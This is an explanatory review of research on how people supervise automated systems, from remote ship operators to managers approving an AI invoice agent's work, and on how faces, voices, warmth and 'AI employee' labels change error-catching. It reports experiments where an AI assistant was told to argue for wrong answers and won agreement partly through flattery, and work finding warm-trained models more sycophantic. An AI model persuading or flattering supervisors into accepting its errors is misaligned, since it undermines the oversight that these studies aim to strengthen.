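Some shipping companies want to move this work ashore, where a remote operator would supervise ships that largely steer themselves. This is closer to supervising an AI agent, because the operator depends almost entirely on what appears on screens.

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 people in a simulator. They varied five factors:

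- the participant's background, as a gamer or a ship's navigator
- the time spent passively monitoring, either 5 or 30 minutes
- the number of vessels, either one or three
- the time available to act, either 20 or 60 seconds
- whether the participant had a decision support system

Each participant dealt with two critical events. The first was a handover, in which the automation detected the event and passed control to the participant. The second was a takeover, in which the participant had to detect the event and take control.

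Monitoring time affected how bored people were, but this had only minor effects on their performance. They did worse when they had three vessels to monitor, little time to act or no decision support. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall.

An earlier version of the paper, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng's *Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels* (2023), reports that monitoring time affected performance in combination with time pressure. This may be because a bored operator needs a few extra seconds to work out what is happening, which would matter much more with a 20-second limit than with a 60-second one.

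These results are evidence against the idea that attention declines simply because time passes. They also suggest that a supervisor who reports being bored may still perform well, so a boredom questionnaire is a poor substitute for measuring missed events. Reducing the number of systems each person watches looks more promising than shortening sessions from thirty minutes to five.

The experiment doesn't rule out a decline in vigilance on a real watch, which lasts eight times as long as the longer condition. The takeover was the better test of vigilance, but it came just after participants had dealt with another emergency, which may have made them more alert than they would be on a quiet night. The sample was also small. If each person had only one setting of each factor, every comparison was between two groups of 16, which would reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation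 or more.

The time limits were also shorter than those that officers on conventional ships describe. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues used expert knowledge to estimate how long a safe takeover takes. According to *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), which summarizes survey work by the same group, reaching the controls, regaining awareness of the situation and responding can take minutes. The time available in hazardous situations is also several minutes but varies widely.

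### Sleepiness by day and by night

Longer sessions make remote operators sleepier. In *Investigating the Impact of Day-Night Conditions and Time Progression on the Fatigue*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2023) had six navigation students control a simulated container ship for four hours by day and four hours at night. Sleepiness rose for about an hour and a half by day and two hours at night, then leveled off. On a scale from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep), sleepiness averaged 2.9 by day and 4.7 at night.

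The students reacted more slowly at night on two of the three tests. They took 536 milliseconds to respond to a sound at night and 475 by day, and 533 milliseconds to choose between responses at night and 489 by day. Their times on the simplest visual test did not differ significantly. Reactions to sound slowed over the night session but got faster over the day session, so more hours at the controls didn't always worsen performance.

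A delay of 60 milliseconds hardly matters when an operator has even 20 seconds to act. The greater danger is that a sleepy operator doesn't notice the problem at all. The reaction tests couldn't measure that, because the students knew a signal was coming. The study probably also underestimates the effect of a long watch, because the "night" session ran from 7 to 11 p.m., the students were steering the ship rather than just watching it, and they got a break every 25 minutes when they went to another room for tests.

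*Fatigue as a key human factor in complex sociotechnical systems* reports on vessel traffic operators, who monitor shipping from shore. Their fatigue, sleepiness and mental workload rose during real morning, afternoon and night shifts, which had no scheduled breaks. The rise was considerably larger at night, but the night shift lasted ten hours and the others seven, so the study can't separate the effect of working at night from the effect of working longer.

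### Several ships at once

Remote operation saves more money if one person can watch several ships. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a "six-ships concept" for open sea with little traffic, in which an operator spends about ten minutes of each hour on each vessel. Each ship goes unwatched for 50 minutes at a time, unless an alarm calls the operator back. At the *Royal Majesty*'s speed of 14 knots, a ship covers almost 12 nautical miles in that time. If a fault triggers no alarm, even an operator who isn't complacent and follows the schedule perfectly could miss it for most of an hour.

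MEGURI 2040, a Japanese program to develop autonomous ships, has been studying how many vessels one person can handle. Murai (2026), in *Multi-vessel Monitoring*, had an experienced captain watch replayed data from four vessels while wearing an eye tracker. The captain's gaze depended on how congested the sea was, and mental workload stayed stable. This is encouraging, but the test was small and used an expert, and a stable workload doesn't show that the captain would have caught a fault.

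The number of ships an operator can handle probably depends on where those ships are. Kondo (2026), in *Assumptions Regarding the Envisioned MASS*, sets out a scheme for limiting the number by traffic and sea area, so that an operator could watch three or four vessels only in easier conditions than those acceptable for one. If one ship got into trouble, its operators would stay with it and immediately hand the others to colleagues. Man and Persson (2026), in *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, visited an existing control center that has a similar arrangement with a backup operator. Participants in their study thought this arrangement could be fragile with a larger fleet.

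Man and Persson studied ferry operations with 44 maritime professionals, using visits, observation and interviews. One control center had up to 13 screens per workstation. On one ferry, engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false. Participants worried that operators would apply what they know about one vessel to another, which researchers call the carryover effect. Most of this evidence is about what experienced people expect to go wrong, and the study didn't measure how often operators missed something.

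The Japanese researchers also studied who should do the job by having 16 certified officers try remote operation in a simulator and then say what skills it required (Kato, 2026, *Monitoring of One Vessel*). The officers considered experience at sea essential, as might be expected of people who have spent their careers there. However, Veitch and colleagues found that gamers did about as well as navigators. Kato notes that remote operators are not yet in service, so studies of their work still rely mostly on simulators and related jobs.

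### What carries over to software

Supervising an invoice agent differs from supervising a ship in several ways that affect attention:

| | Ship | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Event rate | Long quiet periods, with rare critical events | Dozens of decisions a day, most of them correct |
| Time to act | Seconds to minutes in an emergency, hours for a slow drift | Until the manager approves the payment |
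| Physical cues | Motion, sound, smell and the view from the bridge, mostly lost ashore | None |
| Systems watched | One on board, perhaps three to six from shore | One or more agents, each handling many cases |

Findings about boredom on watch are hard to apply to supervising AI agents because the error rates differ. A manager who reviews 60 packets a day from an agent with a 2% error rate will see about six wrong ones in a working week, whereas a ship's officer may go years without a silent navigation failure. The manager also has to act on every packet, which may prevent boredom but allows approval to become a habit. Supervising an agent that runs for hours and only occasionally calls for help is more like keeping watch on a ship.

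Time pressure depends on what the agent can do without permission. If every payment waits for approval, the manager never faces a 20-second emergency, although a long queue can also create pressure. If the agent can send money or delete records by itself, the damage may be done before anyone reacts. In that case even perfect vigilance won't help, so the firm needs to limit what the agent can do.

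Engineers told Man and Persson that they could hear or smell a developing fault before an alarm went off. The loss of these physical cues matters less for software, because office managers never had them. A manager's nearest equivalent is evidence from outside the agent, such as a supplier's phone call or a bank statement. Having such evidence isn't enough, though, since the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had lookouts and a clear view of the sea and still believed the map.

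The need for independent checks carries over best to AI agents, because it depends on how information flows rather than on anything specific to ships. If an agent misreads an invoice and a second program checks the payment against the agent's summary, the payment will agree with the summary, just as the autopilot agreed with the GPS receiver. The second program has to use the original invoice or the purchase order instead.

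The effect of watching several systems probably also applies to supervising agents. The effect fits the flight-simulator finding that people monitored badly only when they had other work. But we can't tell from studies of ships how many agents a manager can supervise, because an agent may need a glance once a day or a decision every minute. The findings on sleepiness are relevant to people who watch agents overnight, and much less so to a manager who approves invoices in the morning.

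The carryover effect could be worse in an office than at sea, because ships differ in size, route and surroundings, while two invoice agents may have identical screens and write in the same style. A manager who has just learned that one agent handles foreign currency correctly could easily assume that the other does too.

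## Choosing a face, a voice and a manner of speaking

Even a plain invoice agent will probably lose some of its manager's attention. A designer who wants to add a face, a voice or a friendly manner needs to know whether these would make the loss worse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the usual reason to think so: language models talk like people, which affects how competent and trustworthy they seem and can lead people to rely on them too much. For a supervisor, the worry is a chain:

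humanlike features → higher expectations of competence → more trust → less checking → more missed errors

Researchers have mostly tested the early steps, probably because a questionnaire about trust is much cheaper than a log of what people looked at.

### What a rise in trust can show

It is doubtful that humanlike features lead people to expect more competence. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested a friendlier chatbot with a name, users found it more human but no more intelligent or competent.

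Humanlike features seem to improve how people respond to robots in general, but they may not help people work better with a robot. Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) combined 78 studies in *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* and found a medium positive effect overall, but no positive effect on task performance.

An invoice agent has no body, and a face alone seems to do little for trust. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, cite an older meta-analysis of 25 studies in which a humanlike face explained about 2% of the variation in reported trust. That corresponds to a difference between averages of roughly 0.3 standard deviations (d = 0.3). Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no general rise in trust, either in questionnaires or in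 a trust game with real payoffs. A design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another.

Even a large rise in reported trust wouldn't show that people monitor less. In the AutoCAMS simulation, participants' trust recovered after an early failure, but they still checked the system often. Checking also depends on workload and effort. If managers trusted the agent too little before, more trust might bring their reliance closer to the right level.

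Carter and colleagues mention a few experiments that measured behavior directly, using a simulated bomb-disposal robot, a drone that searched for potholes and an industrial robot. In these experiments, humanlike features had no effect on measures such as where people directed their attention and how much they relied on the machine.

### An assistant that was right half the time

Carter and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which separated appearance from voice. Through a simulated submarine periscope, 98 students looked at ships and identified whether each was a warship or a merchant ship and which of eight directions it was heading. An assistant called SAM, which had a man's voice, gave its answer first, and the student could accept it or enter their own.

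SAM was right about 48 of the 96 ships. It was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. The researchers warned the students that SAM performed badly in poor visibility, and the simulator gave them feedback after every ship.

Half the students saw SAM as a humanoid robot's face, which people in a separate survey had picked from ten as the most competent and trustworthy. The others saw a camera lens. Each student also heard one of three voices:

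- a flat monotone
- a voice that rose and fell at random
- a voice that fell when SAM was right and rose on whichever part of the answer, class or heading, was wrong

The researchers excluded five students, mostly for inattention, and analyzed the remaining 93. They measured trust calibration with d′, calculated here as z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted).

| SAM's voice | Rated humanlikeness | d′ | Confidence in accepted advice (out of 7) |
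|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 0.93 | 2.06 | 4.99 |
| Random inflection | 1.65 | 2.16 | 4.97 |
| Inflection that signaled doubt | 2.02 | 4.54 | 5.79 |

A student with no bias toward accepting or rejecting advice would accept about 85% of SAM's correct advice and 15% of its wrong advice at a d′ of 2.1. At a d′ of 4.5, the student would accept about 99% of the correct advice and 1% of the wrong advice.

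Appearance had no detectable effect. The average d′ was 3.06 with the face and 2.87 with the lens, and the data were 3.7 times as likely under "no difference" as under "some difference", which is fairly modest evidence. The comparison also has a problem, because students who saw the face didn't rate SAM as any more humanlike than students who saw the lens did. In a follow-up survey, though, 17 people who saw both images rated the face as much more humanlike. The researchers suggest that people's ratings reflect a face only when they have something to compare it with. The students may also have paid little attention to the picture. A manager who works with a single agent has nothing to compare it with either, so the null result may still be a good guide to the effect of an avatar in the corner of a screen.

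The random inflection is a better test of humanlikeness because it made SAM seem clearly more human to students than the monotone did. Even so, they were no better or worse at deciding when to accept SAM's advice.

The large benefit of the third voice is easy to overinterpret, because its inflection rose exactly when SAM was wrong. There were only two classes of ship, so if SAM said "merchant" with a rising inflection, the ship had to be a warship. Students could have decided when to reject SAM's advice without looking at the ship. The researchers had also taught them what the inflection meant and made them practice until they could hear the difference. So the experiment shows that tone of voice can signal errors, and that people use an accurate signal when they have been taught what it means.

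No real agent can identify exactly when it is wrong. Suppose an agent makes errors on 4% of invoices and sounds doubtful about three-quarters of those errors. If a manager checks only when the agent sounds doubtful, at least 1% of all invoices will go out wrong. These are omission errors, and a more convincing tone of doubt could make them more likely.

The experiment has other limits as a guide to supervising agents. SAM was wrong half the time, so the students had good reason to stay alert, whereas a manager may see one bad invoice in fifty. The participants were students who worked for about half an hour. SAM also had a name and a man's voice in every condition, so the experiment can't show what effect either has. Carter and colleagues describe an earlier study in which giving a self-driving car a name, a sex and a human voice raised people's reported trust in it, but it tested the three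 features together.

### Trust as a prediction about errors

Carter and colleagues explain their results with a model in which trust is a person's confidence that they can predict when the automation will fail. This confidence grows when the automation performs as the person expected. When it doesn't, confidence falls and the person revises their idea of when the automation works well. A system that is often wrong can still be easy to use well if its errors are predictable, as SAM's were in fog.

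In this model, a humanlike feature improves trust calibration only if it carries information that helps people predict failures. A face that doesn't change carries no such information, so although it may raise expectations at first, people should soon correct them as they see how the system performs. Carter and colleagues cite another study in which a shrugging cartoon figure appeared when a semi-automated car was uncertain, and this did help people. Under the model, it helped because the shrug carried information about the car's uncertainty.

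In this model, a misleading first impression fades only if people find out when the system was wrong. SAM's users found out after every ship. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people don't find out.

In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability. Half of them then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant. The researchers had instructed it to argue for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some students, and for the wrong answer in all four with the others. The fifth conversation was about a question the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of students it persuaded.

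| | Assistant right in the first four | Assistant wrong in the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students learned whether to listen to the assistant only when they received feedback. Without it, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was at least as persuasive as one that had been right four times (the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant). In the first two experiments, trust started high and fell only when feedback exposed errors.

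A manager who approves invoices is more like the students who got no feedback, since nobody may discover a wrong payment for months. If a face or a friendly voice created a false impression of competence, the manager would have few chances to correct it. Telling managers promptly which approvals were wrong would probably improve their judgment more than any change to the avatar.

### Whether people follow humanlike systems more

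In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants in a simulated drone mission eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. They received no feedback, so any false impression could last.

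In the first experiment, with 135 people, a life-size humanoid robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot projected on a screen. The second, with 423 people online, compared three versions of the robot:

| Version | Participants changed their answer when it disagreed |
|---|---|
| Humanoid that spoke, gestured and made facial expressions | 67.9% |
| Machine with a camera that spoke the same way | 68.9% |
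| The same machine, which gave its answers in a text box | 65.1% |

Holbrook and colleagues report modestly greater trust in the two talking versions. Their statistical test compared people's reactions to disagreement with their reactions to agreement. For disagreements alone, each percentage is based on roughly 850 decisions, so a gap of three or four points could easily be chance. If the gap is real, it comes from the talking, because the humanoid body did not increase trust further.

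The robot's disagreement had a much larger effect, which appeared in all three versions. Participants' first answers were right 65% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 41% when the robot disagreed. Replacing the humanoid with a text box would have prevented very little of that drop.

In the experiment, people who thought their robot was more intelligent gave way to it more often, so expected competence does seem to matter. But participants rated the humanoid about as intelligent as the machine with the text box (4.00 against 3.97 out of 5), which suggests that looking human didn't raise the competence they expected.

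Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports that Sidney Scott-Sharoni, a psychologist there, found in two experiments that people were less likely to follow an AI that seemed more humanlike, contrary to the usual worry. In the first, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they found the AI, the less often they changed their answer. This is a correlation with participants' own ratings, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison between designs. In the second, on moral choices such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you, people liked a humanlike voice agent better but followed a robotic one more. In a driving simulation, they didn't consistently obey either kind.

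Scott-Sharoni attributes this to people seeing machines as more objective than humans. *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (Hedrih, 2023) describes a study that fits this explanation, in which participants went along with an AI more than with a human when counting things but did the opposite when interpreting images. Jones and colleagues found that, on questions with a correct answer, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, although the AI may simply have argued better.

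Matching an invoice to a purchase order is one of the most objective office tasks, so making the agent seem more human might make a manager slightly less willing to accept its answer. This wouldn't necessarily help, because a manager who resists correct and incorrect recommendations equally works more slowly without being better calibrated.

### Warmth in language models

Most of those systems used scripted or simulated advice. Newer experiments vary how a language model writes. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) is the most useful of these for oversight because it recorded whether people checked.

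In one experiment, 199 people received six hard factual questions, each with four possible answers and a chatbot's answer displayed beside it. The chatbot's answers were wrong half the time. Some participants saw them in a neutral style, and the rest saw the same answers in a warm style that opened with "Amazing question!", added emoji and closed with an offer to explore the topic together. Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

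Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (b = 0.72, p = .030). Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. The estimated effect on agreement with correct answers was nearly as large (b = 0.66, p = .057), so warmth may have made people more likely to agree in general. Warmth didn't significantly reduce people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because some people who rejected its answer picked another wrong one.

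Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people visited other pages, but the estimates were very imprecise, so this is only weak evidence that warmth has no effect on monitoring. Most people had a fixed habit, with 82 of the 199 looking at ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never doing so. Only the other 54 varied from question to question, which left little behavior for a greeting and some emoji to change.

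People who said they trusted chatbots checked ordinary web pages much less. This supports the claim that trust reduces checking, but it is only a correlation. The researchers also asked about trust after the task, and someone who had just accepted six answers without checking them might well report trusting chatbots.

The same three researchers got a different result in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). Their 407 participants first read an expert recommendation to set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier in a fictional city. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Its tone was either neutral or warm, and its messages were either plain or full of references to the participant's job and hobbies.

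Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it, and neither warmth nor personal references made a detectable difference. The neutral, plain assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone reduced this effect by about seven points on a 100-point scale, and combining it with personal references only brought the effect back to about the neutral level. Neither the experts nor the assistant had a correct answer, so the experiment measured persuasion and couldn't show whether people had accepted an error.

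These two results are compatible if warmth matters mainly when people are unsure and have little other information. In the flood scenario, participants could weigh the experts' case against the assistant's. *Tailored to you* (2026) gives weak evidence of a similar pattern, though it studied a model that remembers its user rather than a warm one. People who used that model did not accept more of the impossible suggestions than others did, but they may have accepted a few more of the plausible ones (d = 0.17).

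Warmth may also change how many errors an agent makes. *Personalized to Persuade* cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training language models to use even superficial warm cues can make them less accurate and more likely to tell users what they want to hear. A firm that switches its invoice agent to a warmer model should therefore measure the agent's error rate again, as well as its managers' attention.

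### First-person speech and stated confidence

An AI agent that says "I", a humanlike habit, can make people more careful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) summarizes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a language model when it was wrong. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. This is the clearest evidence against removing every humanlike feature on principle. It also fits the model of trust as prediction, since the phrase gives people a reason to expect an error.

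The phrase helps only if the model uses it at the right moments. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the right answer to a question about how to make yourself sneeze, but hedged with phrases such as "not completely confident". In another case, a model gave a wrong answer with high confidence. If an invoice agent hedged on every memo, its manager would learn to ignore the hedges.

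Statements of uncertainty can also lead people to check less. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. When the interface displayed an uncertainty score for each step of the model's reasoning, people did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the links provided than people who saw no scores. They did not agree with the model more often, but they relied on its own scores in place of independent sources. A manager who reads "I'm fairly sure the vendor matches" could likewise rely on that statement instead of checking.

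### Conversation as a way to persuade

Letting the manager talk with the agent looks riskier than giving it a face. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, half of the students talked with the assistant and the other half saw a one-line message giving its answer. On questions that students had been almost certain they had right, those who talked with the assistant agreed with its wrong final answer 42% of the time, compared with 17% for those who saw the message.

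We can't attribute that difference to humanlikeness, because the conversation also contained arguments and the one-line message didn't. Arguments alone can persuade people of wrong answers. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. But of the tactics the assistant used, flattering the student was most closely associated with success, which suggests that manner played some part.

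The researchers had also told the assistant to argue for its answer. A well-designed invoice agent wouldn't have that instruction, but it might still defend its work if a manager asks, "Are you sure this is right?" It is safer to ask, "Which line of the purchase order shows this price?", because the manager can check the answer without trusting the agent.

### Following advice and monitoring an agent

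In nearly all of these experiments, participants saw a question and decided whether to accept or reject an answer, much as a supervisor decides whether to approve an invoice. But a supervisor may also have to notice without being asked that something needs attention, for example that an agent has started to email the wrong budget owner. The experiments provide little evidence about that. Rates of agreement are a poor measure of monitoring because they don't show whether someone checked an answer before accepting or rejecting it.

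Researchers have studied intervention even less. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, measured how quickly 30 people took over a simulated self-driving car when a small robot on board asked them to. They took over faster when the robot's information had been consistently accurate. Both robots were humanoid, so the study can't show whether a humanlike robot delays or speeds intervention. It also measured responses to a request, so it doesn't show how quickly people would intervene when an agent fails silently.

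Interviews suggest one way that a humanlike agent could discourage intervention. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Humanlike AI in the workplace* (2025) describes a study in which office workers in Switzerland used three agents in a virtual office: a text chatbot, a desk robot, and a lifelike colleague called Johan or Johanna. People tended to be forgiving when the lifelike agent misunderstood them. Some also gave it vaguer instructions because they expected it to work out what they meant, as a colleague would. A manager who forgives an error may be slower to report it or to pause the agent, and vague instructions could cause more errors. The interviews show that some people react this way, but they don't show how many do or whether they would overlook a wrong payment.

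There is hardly any evidence on whether humanlike presentation makes attention decline faster. Carter and colleagues tracked d′ over six blocks of 16 ships and found strong evidence that the effect of appearance did not change over the session. But the session lasted only about half an hour, and the students got constant feedback. None of these studies shows what happens when a manager works with the same friendly agent for six months.

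### A judgment on each feature

These judgments apply to agents whose work a person has to check. Designers of companion or customer-service agents would have other goals to weigh.

| Feature | Advice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Face or avatar that doesn't change | Optional, with no benefit for oversight | Several experiments found little or no effect on behavior |
| Humanlike voice | Use it for alerts, and keep the figures and documents on screen | Any effect of speech on reliance looks small, and few studies isolate it |
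| Tone or expression that signals doubt | Use it only if tests show that it tracks the agent's errors | People used a perfect signal very well, but an imperfect one is untested here |
| Praise, emoji and a warm manner | Leave them out | One experiment found more agreement with wrong answers, and another found no effect on decisions |
| "I'm not sure, but..." | Use it for specific doubts, with a pointer to the document to check | It reduced reliance on wrong answers in one experiment |
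| Open conversation | Let managers ask for evidence, but don't have the agent argue for approval | Conversation won far more agreement with wrong answers than a bare message did |

Leaving out warmth probably does little harm in this kind of work. In three experiments with 624 people, Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, found that users want more warmth and empathy from a chatbot for humanlike tasks than for computer-like ones. Checking invoices is presumably a computer-like task.

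The case against an avatar is weaker. If managers like the one they have, a designer has little reason to remove it, and doing so would help less than making the purchase order easier to open. The exception is an avatar that reacts. If it smiles whenever the agent finishes a packet, it signals success to the manager whether or not the invoice is right. Any change in its expression should depend on something the manager can use, such as a mismatch between two documents.

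## Choosing a name, a job title and a place in the team

Some employers give an AI agent a job description and a place on the organizational chart. In Wiles and colleagues' survey of 1,261 managers, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes a firm that calls its agent Kevin. When something goes wrong there, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

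Managers may check an AI agent's work less carefully if they think of the mistakes as the agent's own. Wiles and colleagues, most of whom work at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), tested this in an experiment with the managers they had surveyed. The label led managers to catch fewer errors only if their firms already list AI agents on their organization charts, as less than a quarter of those surveyed said theirs did. It made no detectable difference to how well the other managers checked. News reports usually give the result as a drop of 16% or 18% in errors caught, but that drop applies only to the first group.

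### The same documents under three labels

About a week after the survey, the managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budget documents. According to State of Brand's *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (2026), one budget document described a contract as cutting costs, while the attached spreadsheet showed expenses rising. A description of an entry-level job listed more than ten years' experience as a requirement.

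Managers in the same field all got the same documents. Only the introduction differed:

| | "AI tool" | "AI employee" | "Human employee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | None | ALEX-3 | Alex |
| Who drafted the documents | The manager, using the tool | ALEX-3 | Alex |
| Time in use or on the team | "Recently started" | Six months | Six months |
| Place in the firm | None given | Direct report, on the organizational chart | Direct report, on the organizational chart |
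| Background | Software that works from earlier reports | Software that works from earlier reports | Recent hire from a similar job elsewhere |

Of the 1,261 managers, 857 took part, and 813 of those passed an attention check. Wiles and colleagues could score the reviews of 713 managers. They used F1, which combines recall (the share of errors a manager caught) with precision (the share of a manager's flags that were correct).

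The researchers also asked managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents again. When a request carried no penalty, 98% of the tool group said yes. The researchers had expected most managers to say yes, so they also asked a version in which a request could gain or lose reward tickets. Managers who requested another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the firm's leaders.

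### No effect across all managers

In the whole sample, calling the drafter an AI employee had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. F1 averaged 0.481 in the tool group and was 0.003 lower in the AI employee group. With a standard error of 0.019, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.03, so an average drop in F1 of more than about 8% (0.04 ÷ 0.481) is unlikely. The human label changed F1 by 0.001.

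When the researchers asked afterward who had drafted the documents, about 76% of the tool group answered correctly, compared with 89% of the AI employee group. Some managers had missed or forgotten the label, which could have hidden a small effect.

Managers caught only about 41% of the errors in documents from an "AI tool", so even if the label had made a modest difference, most of the missed errors would have had some other cause.

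### Managers whose firms list agents on a chart

The results differed for managers who had said in the survey that their firms list AI agents on organizational or workflow charts. If they made up 23% of the final sample, as they did in the survey, there were about 190 of them, or roughly 60 for each label. The table's "AI employee" column shows the tool group's average plus the estimated effect of the label.

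| Managers at firms with agents on a chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.37 | −0.069 |
| Recall | 37% | 30% | −7 points |
| Precision | 70% | 62% | −8 points |
| Requested another review at a stake | 50% | 72% | +22 points |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% | −9 points |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% | +8 points |

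The 16% in the paper's abstract is the relative fall in F1, which dropped by 0.069 from 0.44. The 44% rise in requests for another review is also relative, an increase of 22 percentage points from 50%.

The 18% comes from BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues on the same experiment. It is probably the relative fall in recall, the share of errors that managers caught. Recall fell by 0.071, which is 19% of the average of 0.37, or 18% of the 0.39 average after the researchers' statistical adjustments. If so, the two figures don't conflict, and 18% better describes "fewer errors caught" because F1 also depends on false alarms. Managers who would have caught 37 of every 100 errors caught about 30.

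BCG's summary describes a study of more than 1,200 managers and doesn't mention the subgroup. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) also presents the loss as a general result. State of Brand gives the 18% figure and correctly limits it to managers at firms with agents on their org charts.

The result doesn't seem to have changed in a later version of the paper, from July 2026. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that the new version still shows a 16% loss for the same subgroup and almost no change for other managers.

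The subgroup result fits with the null result for the whole sample. Among managers at firms without such charts, F1 was 0.015 higher with the AI employee label, a difference that could easily be chance. Weighting the two groups by size gives

0.77 × 0.015 − 0.23 × 0.069 ≈ −0.004

which is almost exactly the average effect.

It is less clear how far to trust the subgroup results. The effect on F1 was 0.084 worse in firms with charts than in firms without them, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 0.01 to 0.16, so it could be very small or about twice the estimate. Wiles and colleagues registered their outcomes in advance but don't report having registered this split, and a subgroup chosen after seeing the data is more likely to produce a chance result. But they asked about the charts before the experiment and had a reason to expect the split to matter, because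 "AI employee" may sound like empty talk to someone whose firm has none. The strongest subgroup result is the rise in requests for another review, and the weakest is the shift in accountability, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

### Whether the chart causes the loss

The researchers assigned labels at random, so if the subgroup result is real, the label caused these managers to review less well. But they couldn't randomly assign which firms put agents on their charts, and firms that do so differ from other firms in many ways. Among managers at firms with agents on their charts, 31% worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of other managers. Managers at firms with agents on their charts were also more likely to be in lower-level management (43% against 30%) and to have a boss who encourages them to use AI (71% against 53%).

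Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, firm size or working in the technology industry could explain the result, and none of these produced the same pattern. The researchers don't report the same check for seniority or a boss's encouragement. The chart may also be only the most visible sign that people at a firm have talked about AI colleagues for a year.

The result suggests that firms where people already accept the idea of AI employees should worry most about the label. The experiment doesn't show that adding an agent to the org chart makes managers careless, or that removing it would make them careful again. A firm that removes the agent from the chart will still have the same managers with the same habits.

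These firms also can't rely on what managers say about their own checking. In the survey, 66% of managers at firms with charts said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of other managers. But in the experiment, these managers caught slightly fewer errors than the others under the tool label.

### Which part of the label matters

The "AI employee" and tool descriptions differed in several ways. ALEX-3 had a name, a supervisor and six months on the team, while the tool was new. The descriptions also differed in who had done the work, since managers in the tool group read that they had drafted the documents themselves with the tool's help. Any of these differences could affect how closely managers checked the documents. For example, a manager might reasonably check a new tool's work more closely than that of a system in use for six months.

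Under the human label, Alex also had a name, a place on the chart and six months on the team, and had done the drafting. Yet managers at firms with charts reviewed Alex's documents at least as well as the tool's. Their estimated F1 was about 0.05 higher, though this could be chance. So none of those features was enough on its own to reduce checking.

The comparison also counts against human likeness as the cause. If seeming human made managers relax, they should have relaxed most with Alex, the human employee. The test is imperfect because the introduction described Alex as a recent hire, which gives managers a reason to look for beginner's mistakes. But it suggests that the problem comes from giving software the role of an employee.

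That combination could reduce checking in two ways. Managers may trust an AI agent because they assume their firm wouldn't give it a job unless it worked well. Or they may feel that the agent's mistakes aren't theirs. Wiles told HCAMag that people who find a mistake in a spreadsheet usually think they made it, but might start to blame the spreadsheet if they called it Steve.

The data fit the second explanation better. If managers had trusted ALEX-3 more, they should have felt more confident signing off its work and seen less need for another review. But their confidence didn't rise, and they asked for more reviews. The shift in accountability also supports the second explanation, but only weakly. The researchers don't show that the managers who gave up the most accountability also missed the most errors, so the two changes could have separate causes.

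### Whether extra reviews make up for the loss

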